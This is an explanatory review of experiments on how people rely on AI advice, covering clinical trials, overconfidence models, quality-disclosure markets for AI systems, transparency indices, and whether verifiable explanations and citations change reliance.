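The AI in these studies gave a score, a label or a rating. Language models can discuss a whole case, but doctors don't always benefit from that either. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 American doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Doctors who could use GPT-4, then a leading model, had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 76%, compared with 74% for those who used only their normal resources. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors may have distrusted GPT-4, but they may also have asked it the wrong questions or failed to recognise when its answer was better than theirs.

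Later trials have had more varied results. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a 2026 experiment with an AI that made suggestions while doctors talked to simulated patients, cites a second GPT-4 trial in which doctors improved modestly. It also cites work suggesting larger gains when doctors are trained to use AI. Its researchers argue that the benefit depends on how AI fits into a doctor's reasoning as well as on the model's quality.

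In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025), less experienced doctors diagnosed rare blood diseases better after seeing a language model's list of possible diagnoses, but specialists did no better. Much of the benefit disappeared when the lists were biased.

Two trials from 2026 are more encouraging about over-reliance. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists reported that 6.5% of the responses from AMIE, a Google medical AI, contained clinically significant false statements. The cardiologists caught most of them, and those who worked with AMIE made fewer errors overall. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* tested whether a chatbot that prepared patients' cases before they saw a specialist changed what the specialists wrote. A statistical classifier could barely distinguish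 the notes of specialists who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who did not, which the researchers take as evidence that the specialists did not simply copy its conclusions. But the notes would also look alike if the specialists had ignored the chatbot, or if they would have reached the same conclusions without it.

### Overconfidence can look like distrust

A person who rejects good advice may underrate the AI or overrate their own judgement. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) developed a way to distinguish these two causes. In one experiment, 1,501 Americans judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true and were paid more if they were accurate. They saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each statement was true and could search the web. A second experiment tested other ways of dividing the work between people and the AI.

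When GPT-4o gave a probability below 33% or above 69%, participants would have been more accurate if they had followed it. When it gave 50%, which favors neither answer, they were right 62% of the time. They did better than the AI in uncertain cases but lost that gain by overriding it in clear ones, so their overall accuracy was 73.5%, almost the same as GPT-4o's 73.3%.

The researchers then estimated how much weight participants gave to each source of evidence. One version of their model is:

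log-odds of the person's answer = *b* × log-odds of the AI's estimate + *c* × log-odds of the person's own evidence

Log-odds are a way of writing probabilities so that independent evidence can be added together. If the AI's evidence is independent of the person's and both answers are equally likely beforehand, *b* and *c* should both be 1. A *b* below 1 means the person gives the AI too little weight, and a *c* above 1 means they are overconfident. For the fact-checkers, *b* was 0.8 and *c* was 1.6. For the radiologists, *b* was 0.26 and *c* was 0.87 in an earlier version of the study.

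Suppose the AI gives an 80% chance that a statement is true, while a person's own evidence justifies only a 30% chance. Combining the two correctly gives 63%, so the person should answer "true". The fact-checkers' weights give 44% and the radiologists' weights give 41%, so both groups would override the AI and answer "false". The fact-checkers would do so mainly because they overrate their own evidence, and the radiologists because they give the AI so little weight.

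Correcting the fact-checkers' overconfidence would have raised their accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, compared with only 0.1 for correcting the low weight they gave the AI. Their answers also showed this overconfidence, since 29% of the statements they called definitely false were true.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky suggest that professionals know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves but are more open to it. If so, distrust could still be an important cause of under-use in high-stakes work, where professionals make most of the decisions. But the radiologists may have given the AI little weight because they didn't know how accurate it was, or how to combine its probability with theirs, rather than because they distrusted it. The comparison also involves only one group of professionals and one group of amateurs, who did very different tasks.

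The fact-checkers also spent about 40% less time on a statement when GPT-4o rated it certain to be true than when it rated the chance at 50%. This reduced their accuracy only slightly, and may be a sensible way to save time. The radiologists, by contrast, took 4% longer when they saw the AI's estimates.

Needless overrides do more harm when the AI is more accurate. The researchers used the participants' behaviour to predict how accurate decisions would be with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. With web access, the model judged 86.4% of the statements correctly on its own. If people saw its estimates and made every decision themselves, the predicted accuracy was 83.0%. If they decided only the cases where they could be expected to do better than the model, about 14% of the total, predicted accuracy rose to 86.7%. An organisation can therefore get nearly all of the benefit by choosing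 which cases to automate, without persuading anyone to trust the AI more.

### Knowing one's own ability

Overconfidence and the benefit people get from AI both vary from person to person. In *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024) asked 732 people to look at 160 photographs and estimate the probability that the person in each was over 21. Some participants saw an AI's estimate for half of the photographs. They knew the AI was better than the average person but worse than the best.

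The researchers measured overconfidence by subtracting each participant's accuracy from their average confidence. Someone who is 80% sure on average but right 65% of the time is overconfident by 15 points. Without AI, 79.5% of participants were overconfident. The AI raised accuracy by 6.9 points from about 65.5%, but 68% of its users did worse than they would have by copying its answers.

People who judged their own ability accurately gained more from the AI than equally able people who did not. People who were bad at the task and knew it gained the most, nearly 10 points. Overconfident people lost most by overriding the AI when it was right, while underconfident people lost most by following it when it was wrong. Telling participants again that the AI was better than most people would probably not have helped much, since they already knew this and many may have believed that they were better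 than most people too.

Guessing ages is easy to study, but it has little in common with setting bail or diagnosing cancer, and a wrong guess harms nobody. The bail judges who did worse than chance might be overconfident in the same way, but Angelova and colleagues did not measure their confidence.

### Judging AI by its mistakes

People also have to guess where an AI is likely to fail, and they tend to expect it to struggle with whatever people find hard. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI Performance*, tested this expectation with 414 questions from an international school mathematics test. ChatGPT answered 82% correctly, compared with 67% for the people who took the test. Questions that were hard for people were no harder for ChatGPT than other questions.

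The researchers asked 911 people to predict how ChatGPT would do on some of the questions, and another 222 to predict how a randomly chosen person would do. The average prediction for ChatGPT was 80%, very close to its actual performance. But people expected it to do worse on the questions that humans find hard, so their predictions were almost useless for telling which questions it would get right, explaining only 0.2% of the variation in its performance. Predictions about people explained 39% of the variation in people's performance.

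This habit affects what people learn from a single mistake. Suppose a good student gets 99% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones right, while a weak student gets 80% and 20%. If a student is equally likely to be either, one wrong answer to a hard question lowers the chance that they are the good student from 50% to 33%. One wrong answer to an easy question lowers it to about 5%. This reasoning is sound for students but can be badly wrong for an AI, which may fail at something simple and still be excellent at difficult work.

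Dreyfuss and Raux found that people reason about ChatGPT in much the same way. A failure lowered their expectations more when the question was easy, and a success raised them more when the question was hard. Difficulty mattered more after successes than after failures, so people may overestimate an AI that answers a hard question more than they underestimate one that fails an easy question.

In the researchers' model of adoption, a firm that thinks this way adopts AI too late. As long as it expects AI to be poor at other tasks, it won't use AI even for the tasks AI does well. Once it is impressed enough to adopt AI, it uses AI too widely, including for tasks its employees do better. Chatbots have become much better at mathematics since this experiment, but the same problem can arise wherever an AI's strengths differ from a person's.

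Earlier research focused on how people react to algorithms' mistakes. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey coined the term "algorithm aversion" for people's tendency to avoid algorithms after seeing them err. In 2018 they reported that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it even slightly. The more recent experiments suggest that aversion is only part of the problem, since the same person can reject an AI's advice in one case and follow it too readily in another.

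### Stated trust and observed reliance

If trust drives reliance, people who say they trust an AI more should follow it more. There is little direct evidence on this, and some of the best comes from the endoscopists. In individual cases, how confident they thought the AI was predicted whether they switched to its answer, but their general confidence in it explained much less. Experts and non-experts rated the AI's reliability, relative to their own, about equally, yet wrong advice reduced the experts' accuracy more. Reverberi and colleagues suggest that the experts accepted more false warnings of adenomas because missing a real one is worse. A question about trust would not measure that judgement about which mistakes matter.

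A favourable opinion of a tool is also weak evidence that it helps. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, 104 radiologists left comments about the AI and 57 of them called it helpful, though it had not made radiologists more accurate on average.

People can also change how much they rely on AI with no obvious change in their trust. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before a competitive election, judges facing the vote became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, then returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct by defendants hardly changed, so the extra reliance did not make the judges' decisions noticeably better. Unlike the freelancers in Almog's experiment, who relied on AI less when someone was watching, these judges relied on it more, perhaps because voters are more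 likely to blame a judge for releasing someone dangerous than for listening to an algorithm.

Algorithms can protect lenient judges from blame as well. The economist Alex Albright compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive algorithmic recommendations. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30% to 40% more common. This fits the idea that judges expect less blame for a mistaken decision if the algorithm recommended it, which would give them a reason to follow a recommendation even if they doubted it.

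## Does telling people more about an AI system make them rely on it?

Accurate information about AI systems helps people avoid bad ones, but it does not reliably make them use AI more. In the experiments that found this, the researchers made sure the information was true, but most real buyers depend on what developers choose to publish and can seldom check it.

### Why good developers might disclose everything

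In 1970 the economist George Akerlof described what can happen when sellers know how good their products are and buyers don't. Suppose hospitals would pay up to $100 a day for good scanning software and $20 for bad, and developers need $70 a day to cover the cost of good software and $10 for bad. If half the software on sale is bad and hospitals can't tell which half, they will pay at most the average value, $60. Developers of good software lose money at that price and leave the market. Once hospitals realise that only bad software remains, they will pay no more than $20. They can no longer buy good software, even though they would have paid enough to cover its cost. In this example, developers of good software can stay only if no more than 37.5% of the software on sale is bad.

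Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued in 1981 that sellers will disclose the quality of their products if they can prove it. Suppose five developers have software that is 95%, 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% accurate, and each can prove its figure at no cost. If nobody publishes anything, hospitals assume that each product has the average accuracy, 79%. The three best developers gain by proving that theirs is better. Hospitals then know that the other two average 65%, so the developer at 70% gains by proving its figure too. Only the developer at 60% stays silent, so hospitals can work out its accuracy as well. Economists call this process unravelling. If it worked for AI, developers would reveal the quality of their systems without any law requiring it.

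In practice unravelling often stops early, and the reasons are a main topic of Dranove and Jin's review, *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (2010). Proof may be too expensive. If it costs as much as hospitals would pay for eight points of accuracy, the developer at 70% won't buy it to gain five points over the 65% that hospitals assume. A developer may also never have measured its accuracy, so hospitals can't be sure that silence means a bad result. If nobody can check the figures, the worst developer can claim 95% as easily as the best.

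Buyers also need to be suspicious when sellers leave information out, and many are not suspicious enough. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had people play a simple game in which one player had private information and chose whether to reveal it to another. The informed players revealed good news and withheld bad news, and on average they were right about how the other players would react. Many of those other players were too trusting about missing information unless they got repeated feedback. A hospital that buys scanning software once every few years gets very little such feedback. An article on VoxEU, an economic policy website, concludes that policymakers should help customers "understand the sound of silence".

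Disclosure has worked better in some markets where the seller does not control it. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) review several such markets in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*. When restaurants had to display hygiene grades, their practices improved and customers moved towards those with better grades. Public report cards on health care changed what patients chose, but they also led providers to select healthier patients to improve their results. Most of this evidence comes from products that are simpler than AI and that buyers can judge after use.

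### Choosing from a pool of ten AI systems

Erlei and colleagues then built a small market for AI to see how people use information about quality. They recruited 330 people online, who each made 30 decisions: ten about whether a picture of skin showed cancer, ten about whether to approve a loan, and ten about whether a hotel review was genuine. For each decision, participants could answer themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. If they delegated, they had to accept the AI's answer without seeing it first. They earned 30 coins for each correct answer and found out immediately whether they had earned them.

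Good systems were right 90% of the time and lemons 15%. Lemons made up 30%, 60% or 90% of the pool, depending on the group. The pool changed after every decision, so nobody could find a good system and stay with it.

Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others got partial disclosure, a label showing each system's test accuracy as either about 90% or about 65%. Every good system had the higher score, but so did a third of the lemons. These high-scoring lemons represented systems that do well on tests but badly on unfamiliar cases. The last group got full disclosure, which added a rating of each system's training data and so exposed the high-scoring lemons.

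The pool with 60% lemons shows what an imperfect label is worth. It contained four good systems, two lemons with high scores and four lemons with low scores. Someone who picked at random had a 0.4 chance of getting a good system. For someone who picked a system with a high score, Bayes' rule gives:

chance of a good system = (0.4 × 1) ÷ (0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 1/3) = 0.4 ÷ 0.6 = 2/3

A good system earned an average of 27 coins per decision (90% of 30), and a lemon earned 4.5. Based on earlier studies, the researchers assumed that people working alone would be right 55% of the time and earn 16.5 coins. Without the label, delegating to a random system from this pool would earn 0.4 × 27 + 0.6 × 4.5 = 13.5 coins, 3 fewer than working alone. Delegating to a system labeled with a high score would earn 2/3 × 27 + 1/3 × 4.5 = 19.5 coins, 3 more than working alone.

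The researchers expected people with labels to delegate more. They found no significant difference in any of the three pools, but people with labels chose better systems and, in two of the pools, earned more:

| Lemons in the pool | Decisions delegated, with and without labels combined | Extra coins per ten decisions with labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 60% | 36 |
| 60% | 48% | 24 |
| 90% | 33% | 8 (not significant) |

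In the 60% pool, the extra coins amount to almost one more correct answer in every ten. People with labels in that pool did about as well as people without labels in the 30% pool, so the labels roughly made up for having twice as many lemons. The labels helped less in the 90% pool, where three of the four systems with high scores were lemons.

Each comparison involved only 100 people, so the experiment could have missed a moderate change in delegation. In the 30% pool, people with labels delegated somewhat more, though the difference could be chance. But in the 60% pool, where the labels should have mattered most to the decision to delegate, their estimated effect was slightly negative. Participants seem to have first decided on other grounds whether to use an AI, then used the labels to choose which one.

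Experience did little to make up for missing labels. People who saw only names overestimated the number of lemons in the 30% pool and underestimated it in the other two, and their estimates hardly improved over 30 decisions. They therefore used AI too little when most of it was good and too much when most of it was bad.

### Full information and too little delegation

The researchers tested full disclosure only in the 90% pool, with 30 people. These participants could identify the one good system every time, and they almost always chose it when they delegated. They delegated 57.7% of their decisions, while the other participants who faced that pool delegated about a third. They also earned about 91 more coins per ten decisions, equal to three more correct answers, than people who saw only names.

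So disclosure did increase reliance in this case. But participants should have kept a decision only if they expected to be right more than 90% of the time, and most had little experience with the tasks. They kept so many that they lost an average of 147 coins over the 30 decisions, the equivalent of nearly five correct answers.

Erlei and colleagues suggest that these participants may have been overconfident, wanted to stay in control or distrusted AI despite what they knew about it. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations. Fear of risk seems less likely, since across the whole experiment people's willingness to take risks did not predict how often they delegated. If overconfidence was the main reason, more facts about the AI would not have helped much, because the participants were overestimating their own ability.

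### A true label and a developer's claim

Every label in this experiment was true, so a score of 90% was always a real test score. Participants also knew how often a lemon could get that score. The experiment therefore shows what verified disclosure can do, but not what happens when a developer publishes a figure that nobody has checked.

If every lemon in the pool with 60% lemons could display a high score, a system with a high score would have a 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.6), or 0.4, chance of being good. That is the same as for a system picked at random, so delegating would again lose 3 coins. Delegating to a system with a high score stops being worthwhile once more than about 58% of lemons can display one. A label can therefore be useful despite some cheating, but its value depends on how hard it is for bad developers to get.

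Developers can weaken a label without lying, by running many tests and publishing the most flattering, or by burying a weakness in a long technical document. Erlei and colleagues acknowledge that they left out these tactics and the cost of verification. They recommend showing a few simple figures in a standard format that developers can't easily manipulate, when people are deciding whether to use the AI.

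### When disclosure reduces reliance

People who expect too much of an AI may rely on it less once they know how good it is. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024) tested this with transcripts from *To Tell the Truth*, an American television show from the 1950s. In each episode, three contestants claimed to be the same person, and two were lying. The researchers asked 545 people to read five transcripts and pick the honest contestant in each. Participants then saw an AI's choice for each transcript and could keep their own answer or switch. They could win $3 if their final answer to a randomly chosen transcript was correct.

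The researchers selected answers from GPT-4 to create AI advisers that were right 20%, 40% or 60% of the time. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time. Half of the participants knew their adviser's accuracy.

| Adviser's accuracy | Switched to AI, accuracy hidden | Switched to AI, accuracy disclosed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 22% | 14% |
| 40% | 24% | 17% |
| 60% | 25% | 23% |

When the advisers' accuracy was hidden, people relied on all three about equally. They expected an adviser to be right about 60% of the time, which was true only of the best one. Disclosing the accuracy made people rely less on the two worse advisers and did not significantly change how much they relied on the best.

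Bhattacharya and colleagues explain this with a simple model. Let *pᵢ* be how likely a person thinks it is that their own answer is right, *pₑ* the accuracy they expect from the AI, and *pₐ* its actual accuracy. The person switches to the AI's answer if *pₑ* is greater than *pᵢ*, or, when the AI's accuracy is disclosed, if *pₐ* is greater than *pᵢ*.

Disclosure therefore changes the decision only when *pᵢ* lies between the other two. It increases reliance when people underrate a good AI and reduces it when they overrate a bad one. The average participant did not underrate any of the three advisers, so the experiment could not test whether disclosure makes people who underrate an AI rely on it more.

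Disclosure did not lead people to the best choices either. Participants who knew their adviser was right only 20% of the time, which is worse than guessing, still switched to its answer in 14% of cases. Those who knew theirs was right 60% of the time got only 46% of answers right, though they could have got 60% by always copying it. They were about 60% confident in their own answers, but only about 37% of those answers were right. As with the fact-checkers who overrode GPT-4o, overconfidence can explain why they didn't follow the adviser more often, without any distrust of AI.

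Disclosure's effect on accuracy is less certain than its effect on switching. With the worst adviser, people who didn't know its accuracy ended five points below their own first answers, while people who knew it did no worse than theirs. But the uninformed group started at about 31% and the informed group at about 25%, and both finished at about the same level. The gap at the start could be due to chance, and it makes the benefit of disclosure look larger than it does when only final scores are compared.

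### Admitting to using AI

A professional or a company can also tell people that it uses AI, as a hospital does when it tells patients that software read their scans. This can reduce trust in whoever makes the disclosure. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann tested this in 13 experiments, with more than 5,000 participants in total, for *The transparency dilemma* (2025). In every experiment, people had less trust in those who disclosed using AI than in those who did not.

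Ober (2025) reports in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* that students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned that the professor used AI for grading. Investors trusted companies 18% less when the companies' advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less when the designers disclosed it. Trust still fell when the disclosure was worded more gently, even if it said that a human had reviewed the AI's work or that AI had only done the proofreading.

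Schilke and Reimann attribute the penalty to people seeing AI use as a less legitimate way to do the work. The penalty was smaller among people who liked technology or thought AI was accurate, but it did not disappear. It applied whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory.

Trust fell further when someone else exposed the AI use than when people disclosed it themselves. This gives people a reason to disclose, but only if exposure is likely enough. Suppose a designer would lose 20% of a client's trust by admitting to AI use and 30% by being exposed. A designer who cared only about trust should disclose only if the chance of exposure were above two-thirds. People in these experiments also thought better of those who stayed silent than of those who disclosed, which is the opposite of what unravelling requires.

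These results concern trust in the person or company using AI, which can fall even if trust in the AI stays the same. A client who trusts a designer less may still keep hiring them. Ober reports that the penalty may fade as AI becomes more common. The penalty probably depends on whether people assume that everyone uses AI, because once they do, a professional who says nothing will no longer look like someone who works without it.

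### What developers publish

Researchers at Stanford and other universities have scored AI developers on openness since 2023. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), covers 13 developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that companies use to build other products. The index lists 100 kinds of information, and a developer gets one point for each kind it discloses.

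Developers publish much more about what their models can do than about the risks, and they seldom publish enough for outsiders to repeat their tests:

| What the developer discloses | Developers, out of 13 |
| --- | --- |
| Results of capability tests | 12 |
| Code and prompts to repeat those tests | 2 |
| Overlap between training data and test questions | 0 |
| Results of risk tests at the time of release | 4 |
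| Code and prompts to repeat those tests | 1 |
| Results showing how well safeguards work | 3 |
| Code and prompts to repeat those tests | 0 |

The overlap between training data and test questions matters because a model that has already seen the questions can score well without being good at the task. Buyers get the equivalent of the accuracy label in the experiment with ten AI systems, but not of the second rating that exposed the remaining lemons. Many developers also publish model cards, but Wan and colleagues found that these generally omit essential facts. Six developers, including Google and OpenAI, earned no points for basic information such as a model's size and design.

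Wan and colleagues think developers publish capability results because those results help sell models, and say less about risks because disclosing them could lead to lawsuits. Jin and colleagues saw this kind of selective disclosure in their game.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that AI developers' average transparency score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. The two figures are hard to compare because the researchers made the scoring stricter and kept only nine of the 100 indicators unchanged. They also added four developers, which averaged about 22 points, while the other nine averaged about 49. A clearer sign of declining openness is that 30% of the companies they contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% a year earlier.

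If unravelling worked, the developers of the best models would be the most eager to prove their quality. But IBM scored 95 on the index, while Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which make some of the most capable models, were in a middle group that averaged 36. The index is only a rough test of this. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) points out that it measures what companies publish rather than how good their models are, and a buyer would learn little about quality from many of its indicators, such as water use.

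Customers may influence how much developers disclose. The four developers that sell mainly to other businesses scored more than twice as high on transparency, on average, as the seven that sell to both businesses and consumers. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers have more use for the information because they take on some of the risk when they build products on someone else's model. Yet Amazon, one of the four, scored only 39, and another company declined to take part because it thought this kind of transparency was unsuitable for a company that sells to businesses. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concludes that openness depends mainly on each company's priorities rather than on industry-wide incentives.

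Some developers also stay silent when others ask about safety. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety think tank, ranked nine AI companies. The Straits Times' *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think-tank warns* reports that Mistral, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek did not answer the institute's survey. Mistral, which came last, said the ranking did not suit its approach to developing models. Nobody has shown that the four companies lost customers because of their silence, though a sceptical buyer might assume the worst about them.

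### Disclosure for people who never use the system

Disclosure can be valuable even if it doesn't change what users do. Allison-Hope and Wallace argue in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (2026) that investors, governments, campaigners and researchers need different information because they make different decisions. A benchmark score may help a researcher or a customer, but it means little to most investors, who may want to know which board member is responsible for risk. Wallace works for Partnership on AI, which has drafted recommendations on what companies should disclose, and the organization is a client of Allison-Hope, so both have an interest in the idea.

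Their example is Anthropic's reports on how people have misused its models. The reports are meant to help governments, security teams and other developers stop similar attacks. Few of Anthropic's customers would choose a model because of such a report, but the reports could protect people who have never used Anthropic's models.

Published claims also give outsiders something to test. If a developer states that its scanning software misses 5% of tumours, a hospital can compare that figure with its own biopsy results, and an auditor or regulator can ask how the developer calculated it. Nine of the 13 developers in the index publish a list of the risks they considered, which outside researchers can use to design their own tests. All 13 publish a log of changes to their models, so a customer can at least find out whether a model has changed since the customer tested it.

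A recorded claim also lets the hospital show what the developer promised if the software turns out to miss 20% of tumours. This gives developers a reason to be accurate, provided that someone checks and that a false claim has consequences for them, but it also gives them a reason to say less. All 13 developers publish their terms of use, which Wan and colleagues note can help a developer defend itself in court, but only four publish the results of risk tests, which could be used against them there.

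## Does being able to check an answer change whether people rely on it?

People reject more of an AI's mistakes when they can check its answers easily. When checking takes effort, they rarely do it, and they may still trust an answer just because it looks easy to check.

### Why a marked path helps more than a list of reasons

Developers often add explanations to AI advice to help people judge when to follow it. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. On this view, the explanation doesn't have to describe accurately how the AI reached the answer.

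Their main example is a maze. An AI predicts that there is a way through, and a person must decide whether this is true. Without an explanation, the person can either accept the AI's answer or solve the maze alone. If the AI also marks a path, the person can trace it to see whether it crosses a wall. They can then accept the paths that work and put their effort into the mazes where the AI failed.

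Suppose the AI is right with probability *a*, the person working alone is right with probability *h*, and checking always shows whether the AI is right. If the person is equally good at the cases the AI gets wrong, their accuracy with its help is:

*a* + (1 − *a*) × *h*

In one of Fok and Weld's examples, the person is right 80% of the time and the AI 10%. If the person can recognise the AI's correct answers, together they are right 82% of the time (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8), so even a very poor AI helps a little.

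Many explanations instead list the features that influenced the AI most. A judge might learn that a defendant's age raised the predicted risk more than past convictions did, but still not know whether the prediction is right. Fok and Weld also describe a film review that praises the special effects but concludes that the film was terrible. An AI calls the review positive and highlights the praise. Someone who reads only the highlighted words will probably accept the mistake, because the praise alone doesn't show whether the whole review is positive. But if the question is where Einstein was born, a highlighted sentence from a trusted source saying that he was born in Ulm is enough to verify the answer.

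Even a marked path doesn't always show whether an answer is right. A path that crosses a wall is wrong, but there may be another way through. If the question is which of three exits is closest, a path to one exit doesn't show that the other two are farther away.

Fok and Weld compiled 29 results from earlier experiments and judged that in 24 of them, the explanations did not let people verify the AI's answer. In 21 of those 24, people using the AI did no better than the better of the AI alone and people alone. In the other three they did, but they also did when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. In all five experiments with verifiable explanations, people using the AI did better than either alone. This fits the theory well, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the results were known, and the experiments differed in many other ways.

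### Explanations that make wrong answers more convincing

Two of the 29 results come from *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2020), which tested whether explanations help when the AI is about as accurate as the people using it. Online workers decided whether reviews of beers and books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. On the beer reviews, workers alone were 82% accurate and the AI was 84%. Workers who saw the AI's answers and confidence reached 89%. When the AI also highlighted the words that had influenced it most, they reached 88%, which was not a significant change. In all three tasks, no explanation significantly improved accuracy over showing only the AI's answers and confidence, even when a researcher chose the phrases to highlight in the reviews or wrote short arguments for the logic questions.

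On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made workers more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong, because they accepted more of its answers in both cases. But on the book reviews, explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people found it easy to judge the reviews that the AI got wrong, so the workers may have noticed its mistakes and learned to rely on it less.

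Workers liked the explanations more than their results justified. On the beer reviews, 70% of those who saw highlights chosen by a researcher said the AI's help was useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the AI's confidence. A developer who asked customers whether the explanations helped could easily conclude that the explanations were working.

### Making the check cheaper

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested how the effort of checking an AI's answer affects over-reliance. In five studies with 731 people, participants chose which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI that was usually right about 80% of the time. Some saw only its choice of exit, while others also saw its path. Whenever the AI was wrong, the path crossed a wall. The researchers measured over-reliance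 as the share of the AI's wrong answers that people accepted.

| Comparison | Effect on over-reliance |
| --- | --- |
| Marked path or no path, small maze (10 × 10) | No clear difference |
| Marked path or no path, medium maze (25 × 25) | No clear difference |
| Marked path or no path, large maze (50 × 50) | Lower with the path |
| Marked path or written directions, medium and large mazes | Lower with the marked path |
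| Path that turns blue after crossing a wall, large maze | Fell to zero |
| Bonus of 50 cents or 1 cent per correct answer, large maze | Lower with the larger bonus |

A marked path saves people little work in a small maze, where finding the exit is about as easy as checking the path, but it saves a lot in a large maze. Written directions such as "left, up, right" contain the same information, but following them takes so much effort that they didn't reduce over-reliance compared with giving no explanation. The researchers had expected the marked path to help in medium mazes too, but it didn't, so apparently people change what they do only when it saves them a lot of work.

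The bonus result suggests that people also consider what a check is worth. If the AI is wrong a fifth of the time, checking its answer can earn a participant at most 10 cents on average with the larger bonus and 0.2 cents with the smaller one. In the last study, participants valued explanations more when they were easier to check, and also when the mazes were harder.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tried to keep trust from affecting these results by not telling participants how accurate the AI was and giving no feedback during the main rounds. Easier checking therefore probably changed reliance without first changing trust. But the explanations were unusually good, because every wrong answer came with a visible mistake. Only 15 people saw the blue path, so it is weak evidence that over-reliance can disappear.

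### Learning from results

Someone who can't check an answer before acting on it may still find out later whether it was right. *Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2021) compared this kind of feedback with explanations in two online experiments, with 800 and 711 people. Participants read about couples who had met through speed dating and estimated how likely each couple was to want a second date. They then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. Some also saw a chart of the factors that most affected the AI's estimates, either in general or for that couple. Some learned after each answer whether the couple had gone on a second date.

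The researchers measured how far participants moved towards the AI:

weight of advice = (first estimate − final estimate) ÷ (first estimate − AI's estimate)

Someone who starts at 40%, sees the AI's estimate of 80% and moves to 60% has a weight of advice of 0.5. Ahn and colleagues call weight of advice behavioural trust, but it measures reliance.

Feedback raised reliance by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. The charts raised it by roughly 0.1 to 0.15, and most of these smaller effects could have been chance. The AI's estimates made participants more accurate in every group, by these amounts:

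| Explanation | Reduction in error without feedback | Reduction in error with feedback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 14.6% | 18.5% |
| Factors that matter in general | 17.0% | 22.1% |
| Factors that mattered for this couple | 15.8% | 21.4% |

The charts had no significant effect on accuracy. Feedback significantly improved accuracy in the first experiment but not in the second, and it affected accuracy less than it affected reliance. Participants who got feedback may also have learned something about dating, so the improvement may not all have come from using the AI better.

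Feedback sometimes reduced reliance. Participants gave the AI less weight in the next round when following it had just made their estimate worse. Reliance rose overall, but the AI in this experiment was more accurate than most participants. The same feedback about a bad AI would probably have reduced reliance.

Fok and Weld argue that when people can't check an answer, we should judge their reliance by what they could have expected. Suppose a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999%. If the person follows the AI and it turns out to be wrong, the usual definition counts this as over-reliance, although following it was the sensible choice. Similarly, two loan applicants with identical files may get the same favourable prediction, but one repays and the other defaults. A loan officer who accepts both predictions has made equally good decisions, even though one loan wasn't repaid.

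People can use an overall track record only to decide whether to follow an AI in general. To do better than the AI, they also need to know when it is likely to fail, as experienced photographers know that automatic exposure can go wrong in snow. People often misjudge when an AI will fail, as Dreyfuss and Raux found with ChatGPT and mathematics questions. The record also becomes less useful when the systems change, as they did in the simulated market with ten AI systems.

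### Citations that raise trust even when they are wrong

Chatbots and AI search tools often cite web pages so users can check the answers. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, tested how such links affect trust in an experiment with 4,927 American adults. Participants read AI answers from Google to questions such as whether gun control reduces crime and how often adults need vaccines. Those who saw links to sources trusted the answers more and were more willing to share them. Broken or invented links had the same effect as valid ones.

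Another group read Google's explanation of how its AI search works, including a statement that it uses high-quality web results to reduce errors. This did not change trust on average, though it raised trust among people who had never used generative AI. The developer's own statement therefore raised trust less than offering a way to check the answer, as claim 2 predicts. But invalid links don't let people check the answer, so if they raise trust just as much as valid ones, a developer can gain trust by seeming verifiable without finding good sources.

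Trust fell, however, when Li and Aral coloured the passages where the AI's confidence was low. It fell by less when they also coloured the passages where its confidence was high.

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, found that people notice some bad citations. They had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each answer had zero, one or five citations, either relevant or taken at random from other people's questions. Participants trusted answers with citations more than those without, but they trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones. Five citations raised trust no more than one did. Random links may be easier to notice than the invalid links in Li and Aral's experiment, because a web address about football looks odd below an answer about the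 moon.

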